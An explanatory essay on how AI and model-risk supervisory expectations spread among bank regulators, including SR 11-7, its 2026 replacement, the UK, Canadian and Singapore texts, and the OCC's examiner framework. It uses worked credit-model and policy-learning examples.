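# How AI supervisory expectations spread across sectors and jurisdictions

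## What supervisory expectations are and what it means for them to spread

A supervisory expectation is a regulator's statement of what it will look for when it examines a firm. Regulators usually publish these expectations as guidance rather than binding law. In 2011 two US banking agencies issued guidance telling banks how to govern the statistical models they use to price loans and estimate losses. Financial supervisors in several countries have since issued expectations about artificial intelligence. Similar texts have appeared outside finance, and some writers now propose bank-style supervision for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Political scientists call this kind of spread policy diffusion.

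Most of the expectations covered here come from or pass through six bodies. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also supervises bank holding companies, some state-chartered banks and the US operations of foreign banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the US Treasury, supervises nationally chartered banks. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is the country's central bank and only financial services regulator, according to the law firm CMS's guide *Financial services in Singapore*. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and supervisors from the main financial centres to agree standards, which have no legal force until national authorities write them into their own rules. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 governments set up in 2009, monitors risks to the world financial system and coordinates the authorities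 that deal with them. US states regulate insurance, and their commissioners draft model laws and bulletins together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC).

### Law, regulation, guidance and supervision

In the United States, a bank's obligations begin with statute. Section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act gives the banking agencies power to act against a bank that engages in an "unsafe or unsound practice", but does not define the phrase. The next step is regulation, in which an agency proposes a rule, invites comments and then issues a text with the force of law. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, proposed a definition of the phrase in October 2025, received 36 comments and published a final rule in the Federal Register (2026) that took effect on 2 November 2026.

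Guidance ranks below regulation and is not binding. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC jointly issued the current American guidance on model risk management, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, to replace the 2011 version. Model risk management is the practice of listing, testing, independently challenging and monitoring the models on which a firm relies. The guidance states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but a footnote adds that the agencies may still act where poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to an unsafe or unsound practice.

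In Singapore, a firm that contravenes MAS's regulations or directions commits a criminal offence. MAS's guidelines are not legally binding, but how closely a firm observes them may affect MAS's overall assessment of the firm's risk, according to Baker McKenzie's *What are the main sources of regulatory laws in your jurisdiction?* Ignoring a guideline in Singapore can therefore have an official consequence of a kind that the American agencies disclaimed in 2026.

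Supervision applies all this to a particular firm. Hsu (2024), in *Evolving Bank Supervision*, a speech he gave as acting head of the OCC, likened regulation to speed limits and supervision to safe driving. MAS's *Tenets of Effective Regulation* makes the same distinction, defining regulation as creating and applying enforceable rules, and supervision as monitoring and assessing a firm's risks, governance, controls and conduct. Outsiders can also see less of supervision than of regulation. The historians Peter Conti-Brown and Sean Vanatta, whom Hsu quotes, call regulation "highly choreographed" and supervision "mostly secret". A foreign authority that wants to copy the American approach can read the published guidance but not the confidential letters in which American examiners applied it to individual banks.

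### How guidance gains force in an examination

Examiners at a hypothetical bank that uses a statistical model to approve small-business loans might start by asking for documents, such as a list of the models in use and the reports from whoever tested the loan model. Any single request may be trivial, but Hsu argues that requests, meetings and reviews add up over the years, much as exercise does. A bank that expects these questions has reason to prepare its answers, and the published guidance is the best available list of the questions.

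If the reports show that only the model's own developers ever tested it, the examiners may issue a finding, which the US agencies call a matter requiring attention. The OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) sets demanding conditions for issuing one, and there are two possible grounds. The first is a practice contrary to "generally accepted standards of prudent operation", but only if it has materially harmed the bank's finances or examiners reasonably expect it to do so or to expose the deposit insurance fund to a material risk of loss. The second is a substantive violation of banking law, which does not include a departure from guidelines. Guidance can still matter to the first ground, because examiners and bankers who disagree about what prudent operation requires of a model will probably turn to what the agencies have published.

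Examiners write the finding in a set form, describing the concern, its cause, the consequences of inaction, the corrective action they expect and management's commitment to it, with dates and the names of the people responsible. They send it to both the board of directors and management. The bank then has to remediate the problem. In the example, it would have someone independent test the model, and would repair or withdraw the model if the test went badly. The OCC's examiners close a finding only after confirming that the bank took the corrective action and that it worked.

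Under the OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026), a bank that fails to correct the problem in time normally first faces a memorandum of understanding, an agreement that the agency does not usually publish. The next step is a cease-and-desist order, which is generally public. Federal courts can enforce the order, a breach can bring fines, and a wilful breach is a ground for putting the bank into receivership. An order based on an imprudent practice that has not yet done damage requires that material harm be likely, a stricter test than for a finding, which requires only that examiners could reasonably expect such harm.

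Findings are supervisors' everyday tool. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026) records 121 outstanding findings at the eight largest and most complex US banking groups at the end of 2025, about fifteen per group, and 1,007 across some 3,300 community banking organisations. Supervisors who consider a deficiency serious enough can also lower the bank's confidential rating.

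Critics say this sequence lets supervisors make law without following the rulemaking process. The American Action Forum, a think tank, complains that informal findings often operate as "de facto mandates", and one commenter on the 2026 rule objected that findings had moved decisions from public rulemaking into private supervision. Opponents of the rule replied that the 2008 crisis had shown that regulations were too slow for fast-changing bank products. Some added that weak policies and procedures can give early warning of financial losses. The OCC and the FDIC sided mostly with the critics and rejected the early-warning argument as inconsistent with their supervisory experience.

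As a result, American examiners are now less free to turn guidance into demands. When a weakness falls short of the threshold for a finding, they may issue a "supervisory observation", which the bank need not act on. The Federal Reserve did not join the other agencies' rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). In *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, Guynn and Williams (2026) told the Federal Reserve's examiners to base a safety-and-soundness finding only on actual significant harm to a bank's finances or on "a significant probability of significant harm". They also warned examiners against focusing excessively on procedures and documentation. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve began to review its outstanding findings, closing or downgrading those that did not meet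 the new standard. Foreign authorities that modelled their guidance on the 2011 American text therefore took it from a system in which examiners had more freedom to back it with demands.

### Diffusion, convergence and common shocks

Policy diffusion is a process in which the earlier choices of some authorities influence the policy choice of another. The adopter is the authority that takes up a policy that already exists elsewhere. *Transnational diffusion* (Gilardi, 2012), a survey of the research, treats interdependence as the core of diffusion and emphasizes that diffusion extends beyond national governments. Policies, standards and institutional designs can also spread within a country, and among private as well as public bodies. The same concepts can therefore cover a supervisor in another country, an insurance commissioner in the next state and a technology company.

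Convergence is the outcome in which policies in different places grow more alike. Diffusion can produce it, but authorities can also converge without paying attention to each other. Two supervisors whose banks buy similar credit-scoring software face a similar problem and may arrive at similar guidance independently. A common shock, meaning an event that prompts many authorities to act at once, can have the same effect faster. For AI, the obvious candidate is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If ten central banks issued AI guidance in the following two years, the timing alone would not show whether they were copying one another or each reacting to ChatGPT.

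The opposite error, counting copies as independent cases, has a longer history. In 1889 the statistician Francis Galton commented on a comparison of marriage laws across tribes. He pointed out that some tribes might have taken their customs from a common source, so counting them as separate cases could mean counting "duplicate copies of the same original".

Sometimes the adopted text itself shows that it was copied. Gilardi retells a case from Sharman's research on national blacklists of tax havens, in which Venezuela copied Mexico's legislation so literally that the Venezuelan text referred to the Mexican constitution. Venezuela also blacklisted itself, because Mexico's list had included it. Such clear evidence is rare, so researchers otherwise reconstruct decisions from documents and interviews, or test statistically whether one authority's choices follow those of authorities it has ties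 to.

Diffusion can also leave policies fairly different from one another. The political scientist Kurt Weyland distinguishes a principle, which gives a general direction, from a specific design, which prescribes how to organise a programme, and argues that principles lead to more varied reforms. "Banks should use AI fairly" is a principle, while a requirement that staff independent of the developers test every credit model before use is a specific design. Two countries could both adopt the principle and still require quite different things of their banks.

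### Four mechanisms of diffusion

Researchers usually sort the ways one authority influences another into learning, emulation, competition and coercion. For example, a central bank deciding whether to issue guidance on banks' use of AI could be influenced in any of these ways.

- Learning means adopting a policy because others' experience changes one's beliefs about what it does. The central bank would issue the guidance after seeing evidence that banks abroad caught more faulty models once their supervisors asked for independent testing.
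- Emulation means adopting a policy because respected peers have it or because it has become the proper thing to have, whatever its results. The central bank would issue the guidance because every supervisor it admires already has some, and a modern central bank ought to.
- Competition means changing a policy in response to others' policies in order to attract or keep business, investment or influence. The central bank would write its guidance with an eye on a neighbouring financial centre, perhaps making it lighter so that banks do not move their AI teams there.
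- Coercion means adopting a policy because a stronger body imposes it or attaches rewards or penalties to it. The central bank would issue the guidance because an international lender had made it a condition of a loan.

The published guidance could read much the same in all four cases, and a real central bank may well have several of these motives at once. Gilardi thinks coercion does not strictly belong on the list, because a lender imposes conditions from the top down, while diffusion is influence between equals. He includes it because much of the literature does.

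Some political scientists object to the whole list. They argue that researchers assembled it inductively from separate literatures rather than deriving it from a common set of dimensions. Learning, competition and coercion all assume that governments calculate consequences, which leaves emulation as a residual category for everything to do with norms. Only coercion allows for unequal power. The individual concepts are also loose. Learning can mean that a government revises its estimate of a policy's effects using foreign data, or that a circle of experts comes to agree on what everyone should believe, which is hard to distinguish from emulation. Studies have also used the same indicators for different mechanisms, and geographical closeness, a popular indicator, fits any of them. The critics would instead start by asking whether actors follow calculation or shared ideas and whether their relations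 are equal or unequal. The combinations of answers give four new types of diffusion, which they name after the motives of interest, rights, ideology and recognition.

This criticism of the definitions is largely right. The old list of four mechanisms remains useful because most of the empirical research uses it, and because each mechanism calls for different evidence. An investigator would look at results from abroad for learning, an authority's choice of peers for emulation, banks' threats to relocate for competition, and loan agreements for coercion. The proposed replacement also fits finance awkwardly. Under it, unequal relations between governments, at least among liberal democracies, are meant to rest on law, yet many countries outside the Basel Committee have adopted its standards with no legal duty to do so. The four mechanisms work best as possible explanations to check in each case,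 and more than one may apply.

### Substantive and symbolic compliance

Firms can comply with an authority's guidance substantively or symbolically. Substantive compliance changes decisions, systems or outcomes in the way the rule intends. Symbolic compliance produces policies, roles and documents but leaves conduct largely as it was. If the central bank in the example asks for independent testing of AI models, one bank may appoint a head of AI risk, file a report on every model and go on lending as before. Another may learn from the tests that its model overestimates how much seasonal businesses can repay, and stop using the model. An examiner who looked only at the files might see little difference between the two banks.

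What a government enacts can similarly differ from what it enforces. Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash, whose research Gilardi summarises, found that countries which trade heavily with partners that protect labour rights tend to strengthen their own protections. The effect was stronger for the adoption of laws than for their implementation, so a count of adopters can overstate how much has changed for workers. A count of countries with AI guidance could likewise overstate how much has changed in practice.

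Hsu is confident that supervision changes conduct. In July 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airlines and other industries but left bank operations largely unaffected. Hsu credits the banks' resilience partly to years of pressure from examiners over their computer systems. He may be right, but he doesn't compare them with similar banks under lighter supervision, and banks also had commercial reasons to invest in resilience. In the same speech, he concedes that supervisors are as prone as banks to a "check the box" approach, especially after public criticism, when they most fear mistakes.

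The OCC and the Federal Reserve differ in what examiners must verify before closing a finding. The OCC requires its examiners to establish that a remedy is both in place and effective, although they may draw on the bank's internal audit to do so. Guynn and Williams instruct the Federal Reserve's examiners to rely on a satisfactory internal audit, to close the finding promptly once the bank has fully corrected the deficiency, and not to test whether the correction lasts. If it does not last, the examiners are to issue a new finding or take stronger action, but they can do so only if they notice the failure.

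## The banking framework that others copy

In 2011, the Federal Reserve issued guidance on model risk management as SR 11-7, a letter from its division of supervision and regulation, and the OCC published the same text as a bulletin. The OCC had already issued guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997 and on validating models in 2000. SR 11-7 extended the guidance to a model's whole life, from design to retirement. Another American regulator, the FDIC, was the first to copy it. The FDIC adopted the guidance in June 2017 with technical changes, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

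### What counts as a model

SR 11-7 defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A model has components for input, processing and reporting, the last of which presents the estimates in a form the business can use. The inputs may be partly or wholly based on judgement, as long as the output is quantitative. A formula that estimates how many borrowers will default is therefore a model, but a list of past defaults is not, because it contains no estimates.

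The same guidance defines model risk as the possibility of harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. A sound model can cause as much trouble as a faulty one if a bank uses it for a purpose it was not built for, such as applying a score designed for mortgages to credit cards.

### One credit model, step by step

Suppose a bank with $40 billion in assets builds a model to estimate the probability that a small-business borrower will default within twelve months. The bank uses the estimate to approve loans and set interest rates. In the first year it makes 10,000 loans of $50,000 each, or $500 million in all.

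The bank first enters the model in its inventory, a firm-wide list of models in use, under development and recently retired. The entry gives the model's purpose, owner, data, known limits and last validation date. It also records that a second model uses the default estimates to set the bank's reserves against loan losses. An error in the first model would also leave the reserves too low.

The developers fit the model to loans made between 2017 and 2021 and test it on loans from 2022, which they held back. The model predicts a 2.0% default rate for the 2022 borrowers, and the actual rate was 2.1%. The developers document the data, the method and the main assumptions in enough detail for someone who has never seen the model to understand how it works. One assumption is that a firm's average income over the past year is a fair guide to whether it can make its monthly payments.

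Validation comes next, normally before the bank starts to use the model. SR 11-7 says that validators should generally have had no part in building the model and no stake in its approval. They first check conceptual soundness, or whether the design and the evidence for it make sense. In this case the validator doubts the assumption about average income, because a seaside hotel may earn enough over the year and still have no cash in February. Only 3% of the borrowers in the development data were seasonal businesses, so the good result on the 2022 loans is weak evidence about them. The validator recommends that loan officers decide applications from seasonal businesses themselves.

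Whether a bank acts on a validator's findings depends on what SR 11-7 calls effective challenge, a critical review of a model by people who can get it changed. Effective challenge requires incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on the volume of lending lacks the right incentives, one who cannot follow the statistics lacks competence, and a junior analyst whom the head of lending can ignore lacks influence. If lending managers in a hurry overrule the validator and launch the model for all applicants, the validator's report still remains on file.

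Monitoring starts as soon as the model is in use. The bank checks that the data still arrive correctly, compares the model's estimates with a credit bureau's score and watches for changes in who applies. Within six months, seasonal businesses have grown from 3% to 12% of borrowers. Loan officers are also rejecting an unusual number of seasonal applicants whom the model would have approved. SR 11-7 treats frequent overrides as a sign that a model may need revision. These warnings matter because the model predicts defaults over twelve months, so full results will take that long to arrive.

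The comparison of predictions with results is called outcomes analysis. After a year, the model's three risk bands look like this:

| Risk band | Loans | Predicted defaults | Observed defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,000 | 20 (0.5%) | 22 (0.55%) |
| Medium | 4,000 | 60 (1.5%) | 68 (1.7%) |
| High | 2,000 | 120 (6%) | 210 (10.5%) |
| All loans | 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 300 (3%) |

Bad luck is unlikely to explain the 100 extra defaults. If borrowers defaulted independently, the total would typically vary by about 14 either side of the predicted 200 (the square root of 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98). With only 500 loans, the same rates would mean 15 defaults instead of 10, which could easily be chance. Defaults do tend to bunch together in a recession, so the bank should also check whether the economy is to blame. But the low and medium bands performed almost as predicted, which suggests that the problem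 is how the model treats the riskiest borrowers.

The error is large enough to turn a profit into a loss. If each default costs the bank $20,000, the bank expected to lose $4 million on defaults but lost $6 million. If the loans earn 1%, or $5 million, after funding and running costs but before defaults, the bank expected a $1 million profit and instead lost $1 million.

SR 11-7 states that a bank should act on evidence of poor performance, although guidance cannot oblige it to. The quickest remedy is an overlay, a manual adjustment to the model's output, such as adding 4.5 percentage points to every estimate in the high band. The bank could also follow the validator's original advice. Recalibration, which keeps the model's structure and changes its numbers, needs more care. Multiplying every estimate by 1.5 would bring the predicted total to 300, but it would overestimate defaults in the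 low and medium bands and still predict only 180 of the high band's 210. The lasting solution is probably to redevelop the model using monthly cash flows instead of average income. The bank would then have to validate the new version and recalculate the reserves that relied on the old one.

The board of directors is ultimately responsible for all of this. Under SR 11-7, the board and senior management establish the bank's overall approach to model risk. The board may delegate the work to managers, but it should receive regular reports and make sure the risk stays within limits it has accepted. Directors need to know that the model underpriced the riskiest loans and that managers launched it over a validator's objection, but they don't need to understand its equations. Internal audit separately checks whether the bank followed its own policies. The bank also reviews each model at least once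 a year to decide whether the existing validation is still good enough.

The bank would still have to do these tasks if it bought the model. If a vendor refuses to disclose its code or data, the bank has to rely more on the vendor's test results and on its own comparison of the model's predictions with actual defaults.

### Later texts

Supervisors elsewhere have since issued texts with much the same components. Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA) published eight principles for model risk management in 2021, and the Central Bank of the UAE issued its Model Management Standards in 2022. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, issued supervisory statement SS1/23 in 2023. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published a revised guideline E-23 in 2025. MAS's guidelines on AI risk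 management, on which it consulted in November 2025, start from AI rather than from models.

| Date | Text | Scope | Legal force | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2011 | US, SR 11-7 | Banks under the Federal Reserve and the OCC, and under the FDIC from 2017 | Guidance | No provision |
| November 2021 | Japan, FSA principles | Systemically important financial institutions | Supervisory principles, not law | No specific provision |
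| 2022 | UAE, Model Management Standards | Banks licensed in the UAE | Mandatory minimum standards, with separate technical guidance | No specific provision |
| May 2023, in force May 2024 | UK, PRA SS1/23 | Banks, building societies and large investment firms with approval to use their own models to calculate capital | Supervisory expectations, not rules | No separate regime, but a model's output may be qualitative |
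| September 2025, in force May 2027 | Canada, OSFI E-23 | Federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers | Guideline | Definition of a model includes AI and machine learning, with no exemption for generative AI |
| April 2026 | US, SR 26-2 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Guidance, with no supervisory criticism for non-compliance | Excluded, along with agentic AI |
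| 2026 | Singapore, MAS guidelines | Financial institutions generally, in proportion to their use of AI | Guidelines, not binding, but observance may affect MAS's view of a firm's risk | Included, along with AI agents |

The FDIC, which adopted SR 11-7 in 2017, is the plainest case of an authority acknowledging its source. For other authorities, similar wording is some evidence that they drew on SR 11-7. The PRA's SS1/23 defines a model as a method that applies "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories, techniques, and assumptions" to input data, which repeats SR 11-7 word for word. OSFI's E-23 words its definition differently but divides a model into the same input, processing and result components. These matches would be unlikely if the two supervisors had worked independently. The wording doesn't show why they used the American text, however. Either could have done so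 after weighing its results or because every large bank already knew it.

Each of these authorities also changed what it borrowed. The UAE central bank turned a framework that began as American guidance into minimum requirements for any bank that uses models to make decisions. The PRA organised its statement around five principles: identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage from a model's weaknesses. It also expects each firm to make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework, drawing on a British regime that holds individual managers accountable for their areas. OSFI's previous version, from 2017, applied only to deposit-taking institutions, but the new one also covers insurers.

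SR 11-7 requires a model's output to be a quantitative estimate, but the PRA's SS1/23 also allows qualitative output. This change matters most for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. A system that summarizes loan applications for loan officers produces no estimate, so a bank could argue that it falls outside the American definition, but that argument would be harder to make to the PRA.

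### The American reversal

On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies withdrew SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, replaced it. The agencies attributed the revision to fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modelling. The OCC also rescinded the model risk booklet in its examiners' handbook, its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering.

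SR 26-2 keeps much of the 2011 framework, including effective challenge, conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis, monitoring and the validation of vendors' models. It also describes more fully how a bank can decide which models deserve attention. A model's materiality depends on its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much business relies on it. A bank may do little more with an immaterial model than list it and watch for changes that would make it material. The small-business model would presumably count as material, since $500 million of lending depends on it.

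SR 26-2 drops or weakens several of the more demanding parts of the earlier guidance. It applies only to "complex" quantitative methods and expressly excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and software that follows fixed rules without any statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may also be relevant to smaller banks with unusually complex models. It does not require an annual review. The OCC had moved in this direction in 2025, when it told community banks that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year.

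The new text is also looser about who should do the work and who is accountable for it. It still requires independence for effective challenge but adds that the quality of validation depends on "the rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure". That could spare a bank from creating a separate department for its own sake, but it could also make a review by the developers' close colleagues easier to defend. SR 26-2 does not mention the board of directors, which had ultimate responsibility under the 2011 guidance.

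Before 2026, an examiner who found the fault in the small-business model could have based a finding on the weak validation itself. The statement that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism" changes that. The bank lost $2 million more than it had predicted. If it has $4 billion in capital, that is 0.05% of its capital, which would hardly count as material harm under the agencies' current standards for findings. The examiner would probably make only an observation, which the bank may ignore, unless they could reasonably expect much larger losses or point to a violation of law, such as illegal discrimination in lending.

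A footnote to SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions) from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI stays in scope. The guidance therefore covers a credit score based on machine learning in the same way as one based on older statistics, but it does not cover a chatbot that advises loan officers on the same applications. The footnote adds that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls on anything the guidance leaves out, so the exclusion does not allow banks to run generative AI without controls.

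The exclusion reflects a real technical difficulty. After a year, the bank can compare the credit model's predicted probabilities with what the borrowers did, but no later event shows in the same way whether a summary of a loan file was good. A generative system can also give different answers to the same question, and its provider may update it after the bank has finished testing. These are reasons to adapt the 2011 framework, but they don't by themselves justify excluding the technology. Canada has kept all AI methods within its definition of a model. The American agencies said in April that they planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

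The reversal has critics in Congress and in the states. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged the agencies to scrap the policies that make it harder to criticise banks, arguing that these could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks from AI. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general gave Congress that warning in September 2026 and wanted it to move in the opposite direction from the agencies' exclusion of agentic AI. By contrast, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, has called for lighter oversight where the use of AI carries little risk, according to *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026).

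### Examiners keep asking about AI

Although the guidance was withdrawn, the OCC and the Federal Reserve have begun asking banks in routine examinations to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening. The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* attributes this to three unnamed people familiar with the matter. All three said the questions have become a normal part of examinations, but only one said that AI comes up in every bank examination. The OCC and the Federal Reserve did not comment.

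Supervisors ask whether a bank's AI tool can reach or infer data beyond what the bank has authorised, who has the authority to intervene, and whether the bank has a "kill switch" to shut the system down. They also ask whether vendors and their subcontractors meet the bank's own standards, and some have asked how the bank would leave a vendor after a security breach. According to the three sources, supervisors are gathering information and have not yet prescribed answers. They rely on existing guidance on models and vendors and on consumer protection law. The sources also said that AI is moving so fast that formal guidance could soon be out of date.

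Without published guidance, a bank has to work out for itself how to answer these questions well. State supervisors acted first to fill that gap. On 16 September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the association of the state agencies, released a resource to help examiners assess AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial firms, Targeted News Service reported. The resource contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026) contrasts the resource's coverage of generative AI with the federal guidance.

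By Pape's figure, state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, although the largest, such as JPMorgan Chase, have national charters and are supervised by the OCC. Many state-chartered banks are far below the $30 billion mark at which SR 26-2 becomes most relevant. The playbook therefore gives examiners something to work from at small banks and nonbank lenders.

### The OCC's framework of November 2026

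The OCC followed on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners assessing banks' use of AI. The framework uses "superintelligence", which usually means AI far more capable than people, for everything that federal law already called artificial intelligence, together with the technology's future promise. It does so because a recent executive order adopted the new term. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, and a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

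The framework describes itself as more applicable to generative and agentic AI, which the April principles in SR 26-2 exclude. It has sixteen components grouped under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. If an AI system makes bad loans, the result is credit risk, and the bank should manage it along with its other credit risk.

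The central idea of the OCC's framework is that controls should depend on what could go wrong, not on how advanced the technology is. A bank may classify each use by its potential consequences, how much power to act the bank has handed over, and how much human oversight there is. For example, the OCC says a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. Other factors include whether the bank can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data are and whether anyone can explain the result, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

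The bank with the small-business model might use three AI tools alongside it. One drafts summaries of loan files, which an officer checks before anyone relies on them. Another emails applicants to request missing tax returns. The third releases the money once a form is complete. The drafting tool is probably the most advanced of the three, but its mistakes are the easiest to catch. The payment tool could be a few lines of code, yet a mistake sends $50,000 to the wrong account and may be impossible to undo. The payment tool would therefore go in the framework's highest tier. SR 11-7 would hardly have covered this tool, since it makes no estimate, and SR 26-2 expressly excludes simple rule-based software.

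The framework describes two kinds of human control for the riskiest tools. A "human in the loop" approves each output or action before it takes effect. A "human on the loop" monitors the system while it acts by itself, and has the practical ability to step in. The bank might require an officer to approve every payment by the third tool, and let the second tool send emails under supervision. A bank may also test in advance whether it can detect a failure, suspend the system and carry on without it.

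This document repeats some of the 2011 framework in more tentative terms. In Morrison Foerster's summary, the board and senior management "may" establish how much AI risk the bank will accept and "may" assign responsibility for each use. Elsewhere, the document states that banks need not define a separate appetite for AI risk. Principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for generative systems, but banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their risk management to systems whose answers vary or that a vendor continually updates. An inventory, testing, internal audit and independent challenge reappear as considerations.

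The OCC says the framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks. It contains no enforceable standards, and banks are not expected to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The disclaimer matters legally because an examiner cannot cite a departure from the framework as a violation. But a published guide for examiners comes very close to a supervisory expectation in the ordinary sense. Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026) reports that banks typically comply closely with such guidance even though it isn't binding. Morrison Foerster tells its clients that the framework offers insight into what examiners may consider.

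## Learning from other regulators' experience

A regulator considering a new rule can look at what happened in places that already have it. Gilardi describes this learning as Bayesian updating, in which policy makers start with a belief about what a policy does and revise it as information arrives from abroad. How much they revise it depends on how consistent the information is and how firmly they held the belief.

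### Updating a belief

Suppose a supervisor thinks there is a 30% chance that requiring independent tests of AI models reduces banks' losses. A foreign regulator that already has the rule then publishes a favourable report. The supervisor estimates that such a report is 80% likely if the rule works and 40% likely if it doesn't, because losses can also fall for other reasons.

In 100 situations like this one, the rule works in 30, and 24 of those produce a favourable report. It fails in the other 70, but 28 of those also produce a favourable report. Of the 52 favourable reports, 24 come from rules that work, so the supervisor's belief that the rule works should rise from 30% to about 46%. The size of each likelihood matters only through their ratio. A favourable report is twice as likely if the rule works (80% against 40%), so it doubles the odds from 30:70 to 60:70.

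A second favourable report, from another country, would again double the odds that the rule works if it were based on independent evidence. But if it relied on the first country's data, it would be favourable whenever the first one was, whether or not the rule works, and the supervisor should ignore it. If there is an even chance that the second report repeats the first, the supervisor should raise the odds, but by less than double.

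| Second report | Chance it is favourable if the rule works | Chance it is favourable if the rule fails | Belief after both reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% | 40% | 63% |
| Even chance of being a copy | 90% | 70% | 52% |
| Certain to be a copy | 100% | 100% | 46% |

Galton's point that similar customs may be duplicate copies of one original also applies to evidence. This matters a good deal in finance, where supervisors sit on the same committees and cite one another's papers, so ten documents may contain only as much independent evidence as two or three.

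The supervisor should also ask who wrote the report, because an authority that assesses its own rule has reasons to find that the rule worked. If the authority would publish a favourable report 90% of the time when the rule works and 80% of the time when it fails, such a report should raise the supervisor's estimate of the probability that the rule works from 30% to only about 33%.

### Results, feasibility and political cost

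Regulators can learn at least three things from one another. The most obvious is whether a policy achieves its purpose. Gilardi cites Craig Volden's research on a children's health insurance programme in the American states, which found that states were more likely to imitate programmes that had reduced the share of poor children without insurance.

A regulator can also learn whether a policy is workable. Italy banned smoking in bars and restaurants with unexpectedly little trouble, which became a convincing argument for a ban in Switzerland. A leading Swiss newspaper argued that if Italy could do it, Switzerland could do it easily. Italy's reputation for lax enforcement made the example more persuasive, because the ban would probably not have gone smoothly there if bans were hard to implement. The Swiss could not learn from Italy's experience with enforcement whether bans make people healthier.

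Third, regulators can learn about a policy's political consequences. Politicians who want to cut a benefit may look abroad to see whether voters punished a government that did so. Bank supervisors don't stand for election, but they can check whether a foreign counterpart's guidance led to complaints from banks or trouble with legislators.

Regulators can draw different lessons from the same experience. If every bank in a country adopts a guideline within a year and none objects, the guideline is evidently practical and provokes little opposition. The banks may also have already been doing everything it required.

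### Tests on health care and unemployment benefits

Researchers can't observe policy makers' beliefs, so they test whether governments adopt policies that appear to have succeeded elsewhere. Elkins, Guzman and Simmons did this for bilateral investment treaties, which countries sign to attract foreign investment. For each country, they estimated how strongly these treaties were associated with higher foreign investment in other countries. They found that a country was more likely to sign when that association was positive.

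Gilardi, Füglister and Luyet (2009) applied the same method to hospital financing reforms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Countries were more likely to adopt a reform when other countries' experience suggested that it was associated with lower health spending.

The three also used their data to test for emulation. Under emulation, evidence about a reform's results should matter less as the reform becomes the norm. They found that it mattered more over time, which counts against emulation in this case. Learning would also produce this pattern, because the first adopters have hardly any foreign results to study.

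Gilardi (2010) asked who learns from what, using cuts to unemployment benefits in OECD countries. He pairs each country with every other, once as a possible sender of a policy and once as a possible receiver. He can therefore relate imitation to features of both countries, such as the results of the sender's reform and the ideology of the receiver's government.

Right-wing governments tended to respond more to information about the electoral consequences of cuts, and left-wing governments more to information about the cuts' policy effects. One plausible explanation is that right-wing governments already believed cuts worked and mainly wanted to know whether they could make them and stay in office, while left-wing governments had more reason to ask whether cuts worked.

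Prior beliefs can therefore filter evidence in two ways. A sceptic who starts with 5% confidence and accepts the favourable report from the earlier example will end at 9.5%, which is still far too low to justify a new rule. Another policy maker may dislike the rule and dismiss the report altogether, as a formal model by Volden, Ting and Carpenter allows. Neither would adopt the rule, so they look the same in a count of adoptions. The difference matters because enough good evidence would eventually persuade the sceptic.

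These studies give fairly strong evidence that governments respond to apparent success, but not that they draw the right lesson from it. Lower health spending after a reform might have another cause, and Gilardi points out that a study of learning only needs policy makers to believe that the reform was responsible. Chile privatised its pensions in 1981, and the rise in savings that followed impressed several Latin American governments. Researchers later attributed most of the rise to other factors. Weyland attributes the mistake to mental shortcuts: people paid more attention to a bold reform in a nearby country than to duller cases, and generalised from its early results.

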